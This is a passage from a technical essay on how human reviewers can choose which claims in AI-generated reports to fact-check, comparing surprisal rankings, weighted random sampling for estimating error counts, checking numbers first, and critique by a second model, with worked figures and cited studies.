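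The same mistake could easily happen with AI output. In the 400-claim report, a reviewer with the best ranking finds 7.6 errors, overlooks 5.1 in the claims they check, and leaves 7.3 in the claims they don't check. Even if the reviewer estimated the 7.3 perfectly, they would calculate a recall of 7.6 / 14.9, or 51%, because they wouldn't count the 5.1 they overlooked. The true recall is 7.6 / 20, or 38%. A second person could estimate the number of overlooked errors by rechecking a random sample of the claims that the first reviewer accepted.

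### Estimating errors from an uneven sample

A reviewer can also give every claim some chance of a check, with higher chances for suspect claims. Simply counting the errors found would then exaggerate the error rate. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, correct for this by weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Their estimate of an average over n items is

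estimate = (1/n) Σ [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ / πᵢ]

For claim i in a report, Yᵢ is 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is right, fᵢ is the predicted value of Yᵢ, πᵢ is the chance that the reviewer checks the claim, and ξᵢ is 1 if the reviewer checks it and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, every claim is predicted to be right, so fᵢ is always 0, and each error the reviewer finds counts as 1/πᵢ errors. For example, an error with a 1-in-20 chance of a check counts as 20 if the reviewer finds it and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. The estimated number of errors is therefore right on average, even if the scores are poor.

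Suppose a score marks 100 of the 400 claims as suspect, and that 12 of these are wrong, along with 8 of the other 300. The table compares four ways to use about 40 checks. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of errors (the true number is 20).

| Average checks: suspect, other | Errors found on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 (random) | 2.0 | 13.4 |
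| 16, 24 | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| 25, 15 | 3.4 | 13.7 |
| 40, 0 | 4.8 | no valid estimate |

Finding errors and estimating how many there are call for different plans. The reviewer finds the most errors by checking only suspect claims. For the estimate, Zrnic and Candès show that the chance of checking a claim should be proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error, which here means checking suspect claims about twice as often as others. That plan improves precision only about as much as six extra random checks would. They report needing over 80% fewer labels in their best case, but they compared their method with one that used no predictions, on data from surveys, a census and protein research. In a single report with few errors, the estimate is very uncertain under every plan.

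Confident errors can ruin the estimate. If a wrong claim had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a check and the reviewer happened to check it, it would count as 1,000 errors in a report with 400 claims. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the uneven chances with equal ones:

mixed chance = (1 − τ) × πᵢ + τ × (checks / claims)

With τ at 0.5, every claim in the example has at least a 5% chance of a check, so no error counts as more than 20 in the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy. For the same reason, Ma and Candès (2026) learn the chances of a check from data in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*. Until a team knows how good its scores are on its own reports, purely random checks are a safer basis for an estimate.

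### Surprisal against simpler methods

No published test seems to give reviewers equal time with each method and compare surprisal with reading in order, checking every number and citation, and asking another model for a critique. In the closest study, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, programmers had ten minutes per program and did no better with improbable tokens highlighted than without highlights. Other comparisons hold the number of answers or lines constant, so they don't account for how long each check takes.

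A reviewer who checks 40 claims in reading order finds 2 errors if the errors are evenly spread, compared with 3.6 using a ranking with an AUROC of 0.61. But consecutive claims often share a source and a context, so they may be faster to check. If the reviewer could check 72 claims in order in the same time, they would also find 3.6 errors, and they would be more likely to notice contradictions and gaps in the argument. A ranking with an AUROC of 0.90 would still find more errors unless checking in order were more than six times as fast.

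Checking claims with numbers first may find more errors than following surprisal scores that predict errors only weakly. In the ChatGPT biographies that Yeh and colleagues studied, numbers were 2.4 times as likely as the average word to belong to a wrong passage. If the same ratio held for claims with numbers in the 400-claim report, 12% of them would be wrong, and checking 40 would find 4.8 errors on average. The ratio comes from one kind of text by an older model, so it may not hold elsewhere. Numbers and citations are fairly quick to look up, and errors in them can do real harm, so they also score well on the rest of the formula.

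In a small test by Park and colleagues, critique by another model was the best way to choose which answers to review. Each method was used to pick 40 answers from a set of 200, half of which were wrong. Critique by another model found 36 wrong answers, compared with 24 using the writing model's own confidence and 19 using rules based on surface features, which is about the same as random choice. The researchers had matched the wrong answers with correct ones in the same style, so surface rules might do better in practice. They didn't test token probabilities.

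How a team asks a model to choose results for checking also matters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025), models classified tweets about disasters and chose a fifth of the results for a person to check. Asking the model to rate each result separately beat random choice for almost every model and disaster. Asking it to choose from a list was less reliable, because it sometimes returned the wrong number of items and its choices changed when the researchers shuffled the list.

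*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) compared several orders for inspecting lines of code in Java projects written by people. It scored each order by the area under a curve of faults found against lines read. When programmers could inspect 5% of the lines, ordering them by average surprisal scored only 17% better than a random order. Comparing each line with others of the same type, and giving more weight to types that had often contained faults, raised the score to more than twice that of a random order. This was about as good as two widely used static analysers.

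The best results on average came from ranking by the analyser's own priorities first, then by the adjusted surprisal score within each priority level. The language models were much simpler than today's, but the same approach would suit a report. A reviewer could group the claims by how much harm an error would do, then order each group by surprisal. In the drug report, the reviewer would then check the dose before the adjective. If there were thirty doses and time to check only ten, surprisal would help choose which ten.
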